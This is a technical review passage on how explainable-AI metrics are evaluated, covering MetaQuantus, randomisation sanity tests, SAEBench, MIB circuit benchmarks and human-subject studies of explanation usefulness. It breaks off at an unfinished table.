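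Researchers call the testing of metrics meta-evaluation. It is much harder with trained networks, because nobody knows the correct attribution.

### The unverifiability argument

In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström and colleagues argue that this problem affects every score for an ordinary network:

1. Nobody can verify an explanation of a neural network, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.
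2. A metric calculates its score from the explanation, so any uncertainty about the explanation carries over to the score.
3. Nobody can therefore verify the score either.
4. A metric is valid if it measures the property it claims to measure. Showing this would require the true quality of the explanations, so validity is out of reach.
5. A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers can test this without correct explanations by changing the input or the model and checking how the scores respond.

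Software can calculate a deletion area of 7 correctly whether or not the attribution is right, but nobody can check whether that value means the explanation is good.

The first step fails for models built by hand. Hedström and colleagues concede in a footnote that perfect knowledge of a model would provide true labels. The three-feature model could expose a weakness of deletion because its workings were fully known. Even for such a model, the true labels depend on how importance is defined when features interact, and the result may not carry over to a trained network.

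Researchers can also know that an explanation is wrong without knowing the right one. Random numbers don't describe any network, so a faithfulness metric that ranks them above most serious methods has a problem. A metric can therefore fail a validity test on an ordinary network, though no such test can prove it valid.

### How MetaQuantus measures consistency

MetaQuantus, the software released with the paper, first changes either the images or the network's weights. A slight change must leave the predicted class the same, so the software adds noise of at most 0.001 to each pixel or multiplies every weight by a random number very close to 1. A disruptive change must alter the predicted class, so it adds noise of up to 1 per pixel or uses multipliers that vary widely. It then recomputes the explanations and their scores, and repeats the process several times.

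A good metric should be resilient to slight changes and should react to disruptive ones. MetaQuantus checks each of these in two ways:

| What it compares | After a slight change | After a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Should stay similar (result: p) | Should differ (result: 1 − p) |
| Order of scores | Each method should keep its rank on each image (result: share that do) | The new explanation should score worse than the original (result: share that do) |

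Here p is the p-value from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares scores for the same images before and after the change. It is close to 0 if the scores have shifted systematically. For the ranks, suppose three methods score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50 on an image, and 0.72, 0.74 and 0.50 after slight noise. The first two swap places, so only one of the three keeps its rank. The average of the four results is the metric's consistency score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

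Using p-values makes a score of 1 almost unattainable. If a slight change only adds random noise to the scores, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. The statistical test also detects smaller shifts as the number of images grows. In one experiment on 1,024 MNIST digits, the entropy metric for complexity scored 0.009 on this check, although no method's rank changed on any image.

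### How ten metrics scored

Hedström and colleagues tested two metrics from each of five categories. These are the consistency scores for 206 ImageNet photographs and for the MNIST digits, averaged over the image test and the weight test:

| Metric | Category | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Faithfulness | **0.698** | 0.626 |
| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 0.480 | 0.540 |
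| Local Lipschitz estimate | Robustness | 0.615 | **0.741** |
| Max-sensitivity | Robustness | 0.610 | 0.649 |
| Parameter randomisation | Randomisation | 0.697 | 0.583 |
| Random logit | Randomisation | 0.604 | 0.666 |
| Sparseness | Complexity | 0.636 | 0.558 |
| Entropy | Complexity | 0.562 | 0.521 |
| Relevance mass | Localisation | 0.580 | 0.552 |
| Pointing game | Localisation | 0.537 | 0.586 |

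To check the software, the team also ran it on two fake metrics. One always returns the same scores, so it passes both checks for slight changes, fails both for disruptive ones, and averages 0.5. The other returns unrelated random scores and averages about 0.31. Faithfulness correlation therefore did slightly worse on ImageNet than a metric that ignores the explanation, the image and the network.

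Faithfulness correlation was weakest at keeping the ranking of explanation methods consistent. With three methods on ImageNet, it preserved 33% to 34% of the ranks after a slight change to the image, against a third by chance. With six methods on MNIST, it preserved 19%, against 17% by chance. The metric picks random subsets of pixels, so many of these ranks would probably have changed even without a change to the image. The ranks are also for single images, and an average over hundreds of images could still be stable.

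The pointing game had the opposite weakness. In one of the two MNIST tests, it got the same four results as the fake metric that never changes. Hedström and colleagues suspect the cause is the size of the marked regions, because the highest attribution can easily land in a large box even when the explanation is poor. The pointing game reacted more strongly to disruption on a version of MNIST with smaller boxes.

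A metric can react to disruption in the wrong direction, as Max-sensitivity did in one ImageNet test. Disruption clearly changed its scores, so it got a perfect result on the check for a reaction, but only 2% of the disrupted explanations scored worse than the originals. These scores may be accurate, since a damaged network's explanations could really be more stable, but then robustness would be weak evidence of an explanation's quality.

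### Why a consistent metric can still be wrong

Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric need not be valid. For example, a metric could ignore the attribution and return the network's confidence in the class it originally predicted, plus a fixed bonus for each explanation method. The bonuses keep the methods in the same order, so slight changes don't affect their ranks. A disruptive change alters the predicted class, so confidence in the original class nearly always falls, which satisfies both checks for disruption. Even if it scored 0 on the remaining check, this metric would average about 0.75, higher than any of the ten real metrics averaged.

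Consistency is also little help in choosing a metric's settings. Hedström and colleagues tried faithfulness correlation with three replacement values and four subset sizes. They recommend the most consistent combination, which replaces subsets of 102 pixels with the average colour, but the twelve scores hardly differed. Changing the replacement value can reverse a ranking of explanation methods, and the consistency score can't be used to tell which ranking is right.

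Others have still treated reliability as validation. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a paper on health and well-being, quotes the unverifiability argument and responds by accepting only "validated" metrics. It selects the local Lipschitz estimate as reliable and practical. That metric did well in MetaQuantus, but an experiment with uninformative explanations had already revealed a fault in it.

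### Control explanations

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 metrics from Quantus to nine explanation methods and three controls that don't use the network. The first control gives every pixel a random number, the second is a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector), and the third is a fixed blob in the centre of the picture. The team ran a ResNet-50 on 2,000 images from ImageNet and 2,000 from CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs. They also ran VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on the ImageNet images.

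The controls shouldn't come last on every metric. A blob that never moves is perfectly robust, for instance. What matters is whether each control gets the rank that the property calls for:

| Category | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The blob ranks low because it covers many pixels | As expected |
| Robustness | The blob ranks first, and the other two rank low | As expected for max- and average sensitivity, but the local Lipschitz estimate put the edge filter among the best |
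| Randomisation | The edge filter and the blob rank low because they ignore the network | As expected, but random numbers ranked high because they change every time |
| Faithfulness | All three rank low | No metric managed this on every network and dataset |

On the ResNet-50, random numbers also ranked well on two faithfulness metrics, pixel flipping and selectivity (which removes whole patches). The blob ranked first on monotonicity for one dataset and last for the other.

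Some of these failures are more serious than others. Photographers usually put the subject in the middle, so a central blob may cover much of what the network relied on, and ranking it above a poor attribution map could be correct. The edge filter may also highlight useful pixels by chance. Random numbers are a better control, and a metric that ranks them near the top is much harder to defend. They needn't come last, though, because a map that ranks the least important pixels highest is worse than a random one.

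A control can also be a deliberately wrong map. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes one called Fake-CAM, which can outperform leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics.

Stassin and colleagues also looked for metrics that duplicate each other. Sparseness and entropy ranked the 12 maps almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of 0.94 to 1.0. A tau of 0.97 means only one of the 66 pairs of maps is ranked in the opposite order. Max-sensitivity and average sensitivity had a tau of 0.88 to 1.0. Dropping one of the two sensitivity metrics would save a lot of time, since average sensitivity took about 22 hours for a single explanation method, even with five parallel jobs.

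No two faithfulness metrics were significantly correlated in all three combinations of network and dataset. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study by Tomsett and colleagues that also found weak correlations. They recommend using several metrics and reporting where the metrics disagree.

The rankings also depended on the replacement value. Stassin and colleagues repeated the faithfulness tests on the ResNet-50 with black, white and two kinds of random values. For pixel flipping and monotonicity, the correlation between rankings produced with two different values could fall below 0.2. For selectivity, the correlations stayed above 0.85. But selectivity was also one of the two metrics that ranked random numbers highly, so its stability doesn't show that it measures faithfulness.

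### The dispute over the randomisation test

The model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) shows how hard it can be to settle what a metric measures. Adebayo and colleagues used it to reject Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. The method's maps didn't change no matter how many layers they randomised. When they also trained networks on shuffled labels, the method still gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit. They concluded that Guided Backpropagation couldn't help anyone debug a model.

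In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object that the choice of images can produce this result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit just as a trained one should. The two networks' saliency maps can then look alike even if the explanation method describes both networks correctly.

To separate these possibilities, they designed tasks in which the two networks should respond to different things. In one task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and left others unchanged, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each network, and both maps differed from the random network's. In another task, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, but only the espresso determined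 the label. The trained network's map showed the espresso, while the random network's map showed both.

This refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation is always independent of the model, but it doesn't show that the method is good. Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than scores over many images, so their evidence relies on the kind of visual judgement that Adebayo and colleagues warned about. They also acknowledge that they know the correct maps only because they designed the tasks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that results depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

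Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the randomization test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They found that Guided Backpropagation did worse on it than the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but clearly beat all three when they replaced highly ranked patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies. They admit that the blurring test is imperfect too, so these conflicting results alone don't show which test is at fault.

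Their stronger argument is that noisy maps can score well on the test. A method scores better when its maps before and after randomisation are less similar, and they prove that unrelated noise gives a very low similarity on a standard measure. Gradients in deep networks often resemble noise, so gradient methods can score well just because their maps are noisy.

They also show that a faithful explanation sometimes shouldn't change much when a network's weights are randomised. Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks from the top down, which leaves the lower layers intact at first. Suppose the lower layers pass on features a and b but ignore c, and the top layer computes 3a + 2b. The gradient is (3, 2, 0). If random weights replace the 3 and the 2, c still has no effect and should still get 0. If the test ignores signs, c ranks last before and after randomisation, so the rank correlation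 is 1 if a and b keep their order and 0.5 if they swap. An explanation made of fresh random numbers each time would have an average correlation of about 0, which counts as a better score.

Real networks behave similarly. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit in the next layer after the weights are randomized, according to Binder and colleagues' formula. In a ResNet-34, connections that bypass a layer also carried the signal around the random weights, and the scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones.

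Binder and colleagues still agree that explanations should depend on the model. They recommend using the test only to check whether a method responds to randomisation at all, not to rank methods that do.

### The revised tests in Quantus

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test and added two new versions to Quantus. Smooth MPRT averages the explanations of about 50 noisy copies of an image before making the comparison, which removes much of the noise. The gradient methods then scored worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. However, this amount of smoothing only reduced the largest gap in similarity between methods from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

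Efficient MPRT no longer measures similarity. It checks how much more disordered an explanation becomes when all the weights are random, using the entropy of the attribution values:

efficient MPRT = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Higher scores are better. An explanation whose entropy rises from 2 to 2.5 scores 0.25. Random numbers have about the same entropy both times, so they score about 0 even though they change. An edge filter scores exactly 0.

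Random numbers ranked lower on this version than on the original, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them. That can happen when a method's map becomes simpler after randomisation, which the test counts as a failure. But a faithful explanation of a random network need not be more disordered, so the new version replaces the original's doubtful assumption with another.

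The authors used MetaQuantus to compare the three versions on 16 combinations of dataset, network and explanation methods. Each of the two new versions was more consistent than the original in 12 combinations, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With two explanation methods on MNIST, the efficient version scored 0.690 and the original 0.550. The higher score shows better consistency, which the made-up confidence metric would also have.

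The revisions can also reverse the original result. Efficient MPRT, for example, ranks Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. A paper that reports only "the randomisation test" therefore omits an essential detail, which is the version it used. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check. Used that way, it would rule out an edge detector but none of the methods in the 2024 study, because they all changed at least somewhat when the weights were randomised.

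The original version of the randomisation test remains in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a network from the top down and compares the maps by absolute rank correlation. It takes the low similarity as a sign that its maps show what the model uses, but random numbers would also have produced a low similarity.

### Stability scores and optimised explanations

More recent work has extended reliability testing to the explanations themselves. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index based on how much an explanation changes, on average, under small and realistic variations:

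reliability index = 1 / (1 + average change)

The variations include noise, retraining, gradual shifts in the data, and duplicate features, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. They cover more situations than the usual robustness metrics, but an explanation that never changes still gets a perfect 1 on the index. If the index uses ordinary distance without rescaling, dividing every attribution by ten can raise the score from 0.5 to 0.91.

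In Sengupta and colleagues' experiments, mutual information gave some of the most reliable results. It measures how strongly a feature is associated with the model's output across a whole dataset. They call it "non-explanatory" because it gives no attribution for an individual prediction. They intend their index to complement tests of faithfulness, and this result shows why the index couldn't replace those tests.

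Developers can also build a metric into an explanation method. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions for insertion and deletion, and its faithfulness score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. A high score therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but isn't independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. The study also varies the perturbation and measures complexity, sensitivity to noise and the response to random weights. Changing the perturbation is only a partly independent check, because the metric still gives higher scores to attributions that order pixels so that the output changes quickly.

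## Shared evaluation of explanations that are not feature scores

Quantus requires one number per pixel so that its faithfulness metrics can sort the pixels and remove them in order. Many explanations contain no such numbers, so these metrics can't be applied to them. For example, a doctor may see a typical abnormal heartbeat that resembles the patient's, a developer may get a list of the training images that most influenced a prediction, and a researcher may identify the small part of a network that does a calculation.

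Software for evaluating explanations that are not feature scores needs a different interface. Its developers also have to decide again what to change during a test and what result counts as faithful.

| Explanation | What the user submits | What the test changes | Sign of a faithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A number for every input feature | The input | The output falls when high-ranked features disappear |
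| Prototypes (typical examples) | The prototypes and the model that uses them | The input, by swapping in its prototype | The prediction stays the same |
| Training-data attribution | A number for every training example | The training set | Retrained models change as the numbers predict |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | A second network that splits a model's activations into features | Single features inside the model | Only the intended concept changes |
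| Circuit (part of a network) | An importance score for every connection | Everything outside the circuit | The output stays the same |

### Old metrics for a new question

Some explanations fit the same interface as feature scores, but their numbers measure something different. An uncertainty attribution shows how much each input feature contributes to the model's uncertainty about its prediction. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) compute it by running a network many times with random parts switched off, explaining each prediction, and taking the variance of each feature's attribution across runs.

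One evaluation of uncertainty attributions reuses four of the Co-12 criteria with existing metrics. Its version of pixel flipping removes the highest-ranked features and checks whether the uncertainty falls. As in ordinary pixel flipping, this can produce out-of-distribution inputs, which tend to make a network less confident. That effect counts against an uncertainty attribution, whereas it counts in favour of an ordinary one.

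Schiller and colleagues also add a criterion called conveyance, which requires a feature's rank to rise when someone makes its value unusual. On wine data, this happened with gradient-based methods but not with LIME or SHAP. On handwritten digits, it happened with none of the methods, so either they all failed or the test doesn't suit images. SHAP had the best stability score on the wine data, although repeated runs on the same wine ranked the features in almost unrelated orders.

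### Prototypes

A prototype network classifies an input by comparing it with typical examples, called prototypes. An encoder turns each heartbeat recording into a short list of numbers, treated as a point in space, and the prediction depends on which prototypes are nearby. A decoder turns the prototypes into recordings that people can look at.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present ProtoScore in *From Confusion to Clarity*. It takes as input the encoder, decoder, classifier, labelled data and prototypes. A prototype doesn't rank features, so there is no top-ranked feature to remove first. ProtoScore runs each decoded prototype through the model and counts how often an input and its prototype get the same prediction. Monke and colleagues chose not to compare the prototypes with known correct ones because the model may have learned a different pattern, an objection Faber and colleagues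 also raised.

This test also has a weakness, because a classifier that put every recording in the same class would get a perfect score of 1. That may explain a result on sensor data from semiconductor manufacturing, where only about 11% of the training recordings were abnormal. A model trained for one pass over the data scored 1.00, while a model of the same type trained for 30 passes scored 0.41. Monke and colleagues warn that scores for undertrained models can be misleading.

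ProtoScore averages nine metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, into a total. Seven cover Co-12 criteria. The other two check whether the encoded data form clear clusters and whether each cluster has a prototype near its centre. On 200 heartbeat recordings, five models from a method called MAP had an average total of 0.66, and five from another called MSP averaged 0.59. Four of the MSP models scored 0 on the metric for prototypes near cluster centres, and without that metric both methods average 0.66.

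A prototype passes that metric only if its distance from the cluster's centre is less than the cluster's average spread. The requirement is therefore stricter for tight clusters, and a network that groups its data more tightly can get a worse score. A user who mainly wants prototypes that match the model's predictions might reasonably prefer MSP, which did better on that test for most of the heartbeat models.

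### Training examples

Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) built *quanda*, a counterpart to Quantus for training-data attribution. The two toolkits share several developers. The explanations quanda evaluates are tables with a row for each test input and a column for each training example. An explanation of one MNIST digit therefore has 60,000 numbers, one per training image, instead of 784, one per pixel.

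The most direct test removes one training example, retrains the model and measures how its error on the test input changes. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this as the equivalent of removing an input feature. Unlike removing a feature, it needs no replacement value. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and according to quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, in practice the result mostly reflects chance differences between training runs. The test can also understate an example's influence, because if the data contain an image twice, removing one copy may change almost nothing.

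The linear datamodeling score reduces computation by retraining on a limited number of subsets of the training data. It adds up the attributions in each subset and checks whether the sums rank the subsets in the same order as the retrained models' outputs. For example, if three training examples have attributions of 3, 2 and 1, the three possible pairs have sums of 5, 4 and 3. If the models trained on those pairs give outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the sums rank the last two pairs in the wrong order, and the rank correlation is 0.5. Like ROAR, this test measures retrained models rather than the original one.

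Most of the other metrics in quanda avoid that comparison. In one, the experimenter gives some training images wrong labels, then checks the images in the order the attribution method ranks them. A good method ranks the mislabeled images early. The experimenter knows for certain which labels are wrong, but not which images influenced a particular prediction. Another metric checks whether the most influential training image belongs to the same class as the test image. A program that picked any training image from the predicted class would score very well without measuring influence.

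An early release of quanda came with seven ready-made benchmarks, all on MNIST. The software has since grown, and its *Explainer Wrappers* lists methods from several other libraries that users can evaluate. Computing training-data attributions for language models requires more efficient software because of the models' size, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) introduces a library for this.

### Features inside a language model

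A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of activations, and one activation seldom stands for just one idea. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on words that start with S. An SAE doesn't explain a single prediction, so a benchmark has to take both the SAE and the language model as input.

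Developers have mostly compared SAEs by how few features are active at once and how well the features reconstruct the activations. One measure of reconstruction is:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the language model's normal prediction error, H* is its error when it runs on the reconstructed activations, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace them. If H is 2, H* is 2.4 and H₀ is 10, the score is 0.95. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature at a time and still give no insight.

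SAEBench scores more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs, all trained for the study, on eight metrics. One test copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. Another suppresses features related to biology and checks whether the model gets worse only at biology questions.

Better results on the usual scores did not reliably lead to better results on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were worse at reconstruction than some other designs but scored best on five of the eight metrics at common settings. The oldest design was the worst at reconstruction but did about as well as the others at removing knowledge of biology, the test closest to a practical use. On several tasks, methods that use no SAE did better.

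The case for Matryoshka has since weakened, because two of its five wins were on metrics that failed an audit. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's metrics, including one added after the original paper. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that confuses profession with gender, deletes the features linked to gender and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the features linked to one class and checks that only the detector for that class gets worse.

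Chanin first scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is reliable:

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection with 5 features (113 datasets) | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

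For the last metric, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. With 500 features deleted, scores on both failed metrics also got worse during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one.

Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from known features and added a perfect SAE containing the correct features. The perfect SAE scored below 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal. With 500 features deleted, the metric's correlation with the true quality of the trained SAEs was −0.64. Both metrics come from a published technique that sounds reasonable, so the fault would have been hard to find without knowing the correct features.

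Concept detection with 113 datasets, a metric added later, was the most reliable, but even it separated SAEs of similar design poorly. When Chanin compared four variants of Matryoshka, only seven of 34 scores told them apart clearly better than chance, and four of those seven were the old reconstruction scores. The scores that can detect small improvements are therefore mostly ones that Karvonen and colleagues found to be poor predictors of results on the other tests.

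### Circuits and causal variables

A circuit is the set of components in a network, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for finding circuits. Each method gives every connection an importance score, and the benchmark builds circuits from the highest-ranked 0.1% of connections, then 0.2% and so on, up to the whole network.

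In one task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives an apple to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". The software first runs the model on a similar sentence with a different correct answer and stores the activations. It then runs the original sentence again but overwrites everything outside the proposed circuit with the stored values. If the circuit does all the work, the model should still answer "Mary". The score is:

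faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the other one, and "empty" means the software has overwritten every component. If m is 4 for the whole model, −2 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the proposed one, faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that favour the other answer. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two results over all circuit sizes: the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards scores above 1, and the area between the curve and 1, which penalises them.

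On the second measure, where 0 is best, random circuits scored 0.68 to 0.75, while the best method overall scored 0.22 or less on every task. This method applies the idea of Integrated Gradients to connections instead of pixels.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, with 1 as a perfect score. The method that performed best overall scored 0.71, while a simpler one, which replaces activations with their averages, scored 0.78. Yet the simpler method's circuits for GPT-2 were much less faithful (0.29 against 0.03, where lower is better). Evidently, a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well without being the most accurate list of the components that produce it.

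MIB's second track tests whether a method can find a single concept inside a network. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and a method identifies a location where the model supposedly stores the carry. The software runs the model on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and copies only the value at that location into the run on 17 + 25. If the location is correct, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

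This is a harder test than deleting pixels from a photograph. Almost any damage to an image can lower a network's confidence, but damage is unlikely to produce exactly 32. The network also computes the copied value for an ordinary input. The combination can still be unusual, because the rest of the network is processing a different sum.

The test also depends on several choices. The second input partly defines the task: if it contains a random name instead of swapping Mary and John, the circuit has to separate different things. Researchers must also choose how to measure the output and, in the second track, guess which algorithm the model uses. The following figures for the model Gemma-2 show how often copying a value had the predicted effect, averaged over layers:

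| Method | Answer to a science question | Position of that answer | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 88% | 76% | 31% |
| Selected single activations | 82% | 63% | 33% |
| Selected SAE features | 70% | 54% | 32% |

SAE features did no better than the model's raw activations, which fits SAEBench, where SAEs did poorly against simpler methods. The low figures for the carried one may mean that the methods searched in the wrong place or that Gemma-2 does not add by carrying a one.

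MIB was the basis for a public competition in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entries that used non-linear functions to translate activations into concepts did substantially better in the second track. But a more flexible function can also construct a concept that the model doesn't use. Running the same method on a network with random weights would help show how much of the gain comes from the function's flexibility.

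### Which lessons carry over

These benchmarks need control explanations just as much. Chanin cites experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with random features matched trained SAEs on several common tests, including concept detection. MIB includes random circuits, so readers can see that 0.03 is a good score and 0.7 is not. ProtoScore's published tables compare only MAP and MSP, so they don't show how a random set of prototypes would score.

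A method still has an advantage when it works like the metric, and MIB's private test data don't remove that advantage. Methods that swapped in activations from a second input found better circuits than those that used averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because their test makes the same swap. Distributed alignment search learns its features by maximising the score that MIB's second track reports.

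Averaging metrics is also still a problem. Karvonen and colleagues refuse to combine theirs because any weighting would be arbitrary, and the heartbeat results show how much one metric can contribute to ProtoScore's total.

Scores from two benchmarks can't be compared directly, even when both use the same criterion. Continuity in Quantus means that a heatmap changes little when the input changes slightly, while in ProtoScore it means that slight noise doesn't move an input to a distant prototype. A hospital can't choose between heatmaps and prototypes for heartbeat recordings by comparing these scores. It would have to test which explanation helps doctors recognise more of the abnormal recordings.

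## What metric scores say about usefulness to people

A good faithfulness score may suggest that an explanation accurately describes the model, but it doesn't show that the explanation helps someone do something, such as catch an error.

A faithful attribution can help a person less than a picture that doesn't depend on the network. Suppose a network recognises horses by a faint watermark that covers the whole photograph. A faithful attribution spreads importance thinly over thousands of watermark pixels, so an engineer who looks at the heatmap sees only a grey haze. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so its picture would look the same for a network that ignored watermarks. But the picture shows the letters of the watermark clearly, which leads the engineer to remove the watermark and find that the network no longer recognises the horse.

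People viewing a heatmap can miss what matters to a network even when they are looking for it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports a study in which 50 online workers used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. The researchers knew the approximate answer. The workers were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

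That result doesn't show whether the heatmaps were wrong or the workers misread them. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes an experiment in which the attributions themselves were wrong. The researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Their model classified over 97% of reviews correctly, which it could do only by using these words. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention scores, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text, so someone who read the scores correctly would still have missed the shortcut.

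### Predicting a model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or people's incomes as above or below $50,000.

In forward simulation, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted the outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its output and predicted the model's output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

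Hase and Bansal found that explanations clearly helped in only two cases. LIME raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. A method that shows a typical training example raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points, from about 63%. Three other approaches, including one that combined several explanations, gave no clear improvement. Both positive results are tentative, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would pass their 5% threshold by chance if no explanation helped.

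An explanation can leave out what people need. In one failure, a model rated a review as positive, but its output changed to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". LIME listed all three original words but gave each a weight below 0.04, so nothing in its explanation suggested that changing them would matter. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

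The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, but these ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* directly controlled how faithful the explanations were, which Hase and Bansal did not measure. Its 200 participants saw curves that a simulated AI classified by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Random bumps of similar size hid this stretch, so people needed the heatmap to find it. The researchers made the heatmap less correct by shifting the highlighted area.

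| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so accuracy could hardly fall further once correctness was down to 70%. The similar results at 70% and 55% therefore don't show that correctness is unimportant. The difference between 85% and 100% is less certain, and could plausibly be anything from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Real explanation methods may well differ by amounts like this.

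Even fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 who saw them, 23 got at least 80% of the answers right, while many others scored near chance. The heatmaps showed people where to look, but they still had to work out what a peak or a valley meant. People also overestimated what they had learned. Of those who saw the least correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

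### Metric scores and people's decisions

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to decide whether an image network's label was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence. Most also saw a heatmap or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. One type of heatmap came from a separate program that finds the main object in a picture, so it contained no information about the network. The network labelled a third of the photographs correctly and another third incorrectly. The rest had slight alterations that made the network mislabel them.

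| Additional help | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | **61.7%** |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, which finds the pixels that best support the label | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap from the separate program | 72.1% | **61.7%** |
| Three similar images | **76.1%** | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM helped no more than the heatmap from the unrelated program. Similar images helped most on ImageNet but lowered accuracy on dog breeds. But when the researchers left out the altered photographs and weighted the rest by how common each type is in the dataset, similar images ranked first for dogs too. The ranking of explanations in a test with people can therefore also depend on which cases the test includes.

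Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy on correctly labelled photographs with the pointing game and two measures of how well the heatmap overlapped a box around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and those for the other pairings of method and dataset ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Only about two people judged each photograph with each explanation, which makes the accuracy figures noisy and pulls the correlations towards zero. All three measures are localisation scores, so these results can't show whether faithfulness scores match people's accuracy any better.

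According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Colin and colleagues had participants learn from heatmaps and then predict a network's outputs. The heatmaps' faithfulness scores had no clear link to participants' accuracy. On some datasets, participants predicted less accurately when the explanations were more faithful, possibly because those explanations were more complicated.

More recent work has tested professionals. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that differ in what replaces a missing feature. The 37 participants, who included fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about whether cases were risky. Explanations from every version were displayed the same way, and some cases had no explanation.

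The table gives odds ratios for four of the versions. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the baseline. For clarity, the baseline is the average explanation, and for confidence and accuracy, it is having no explanation.

| What replaces a missing feature | Result on automatic metrics | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
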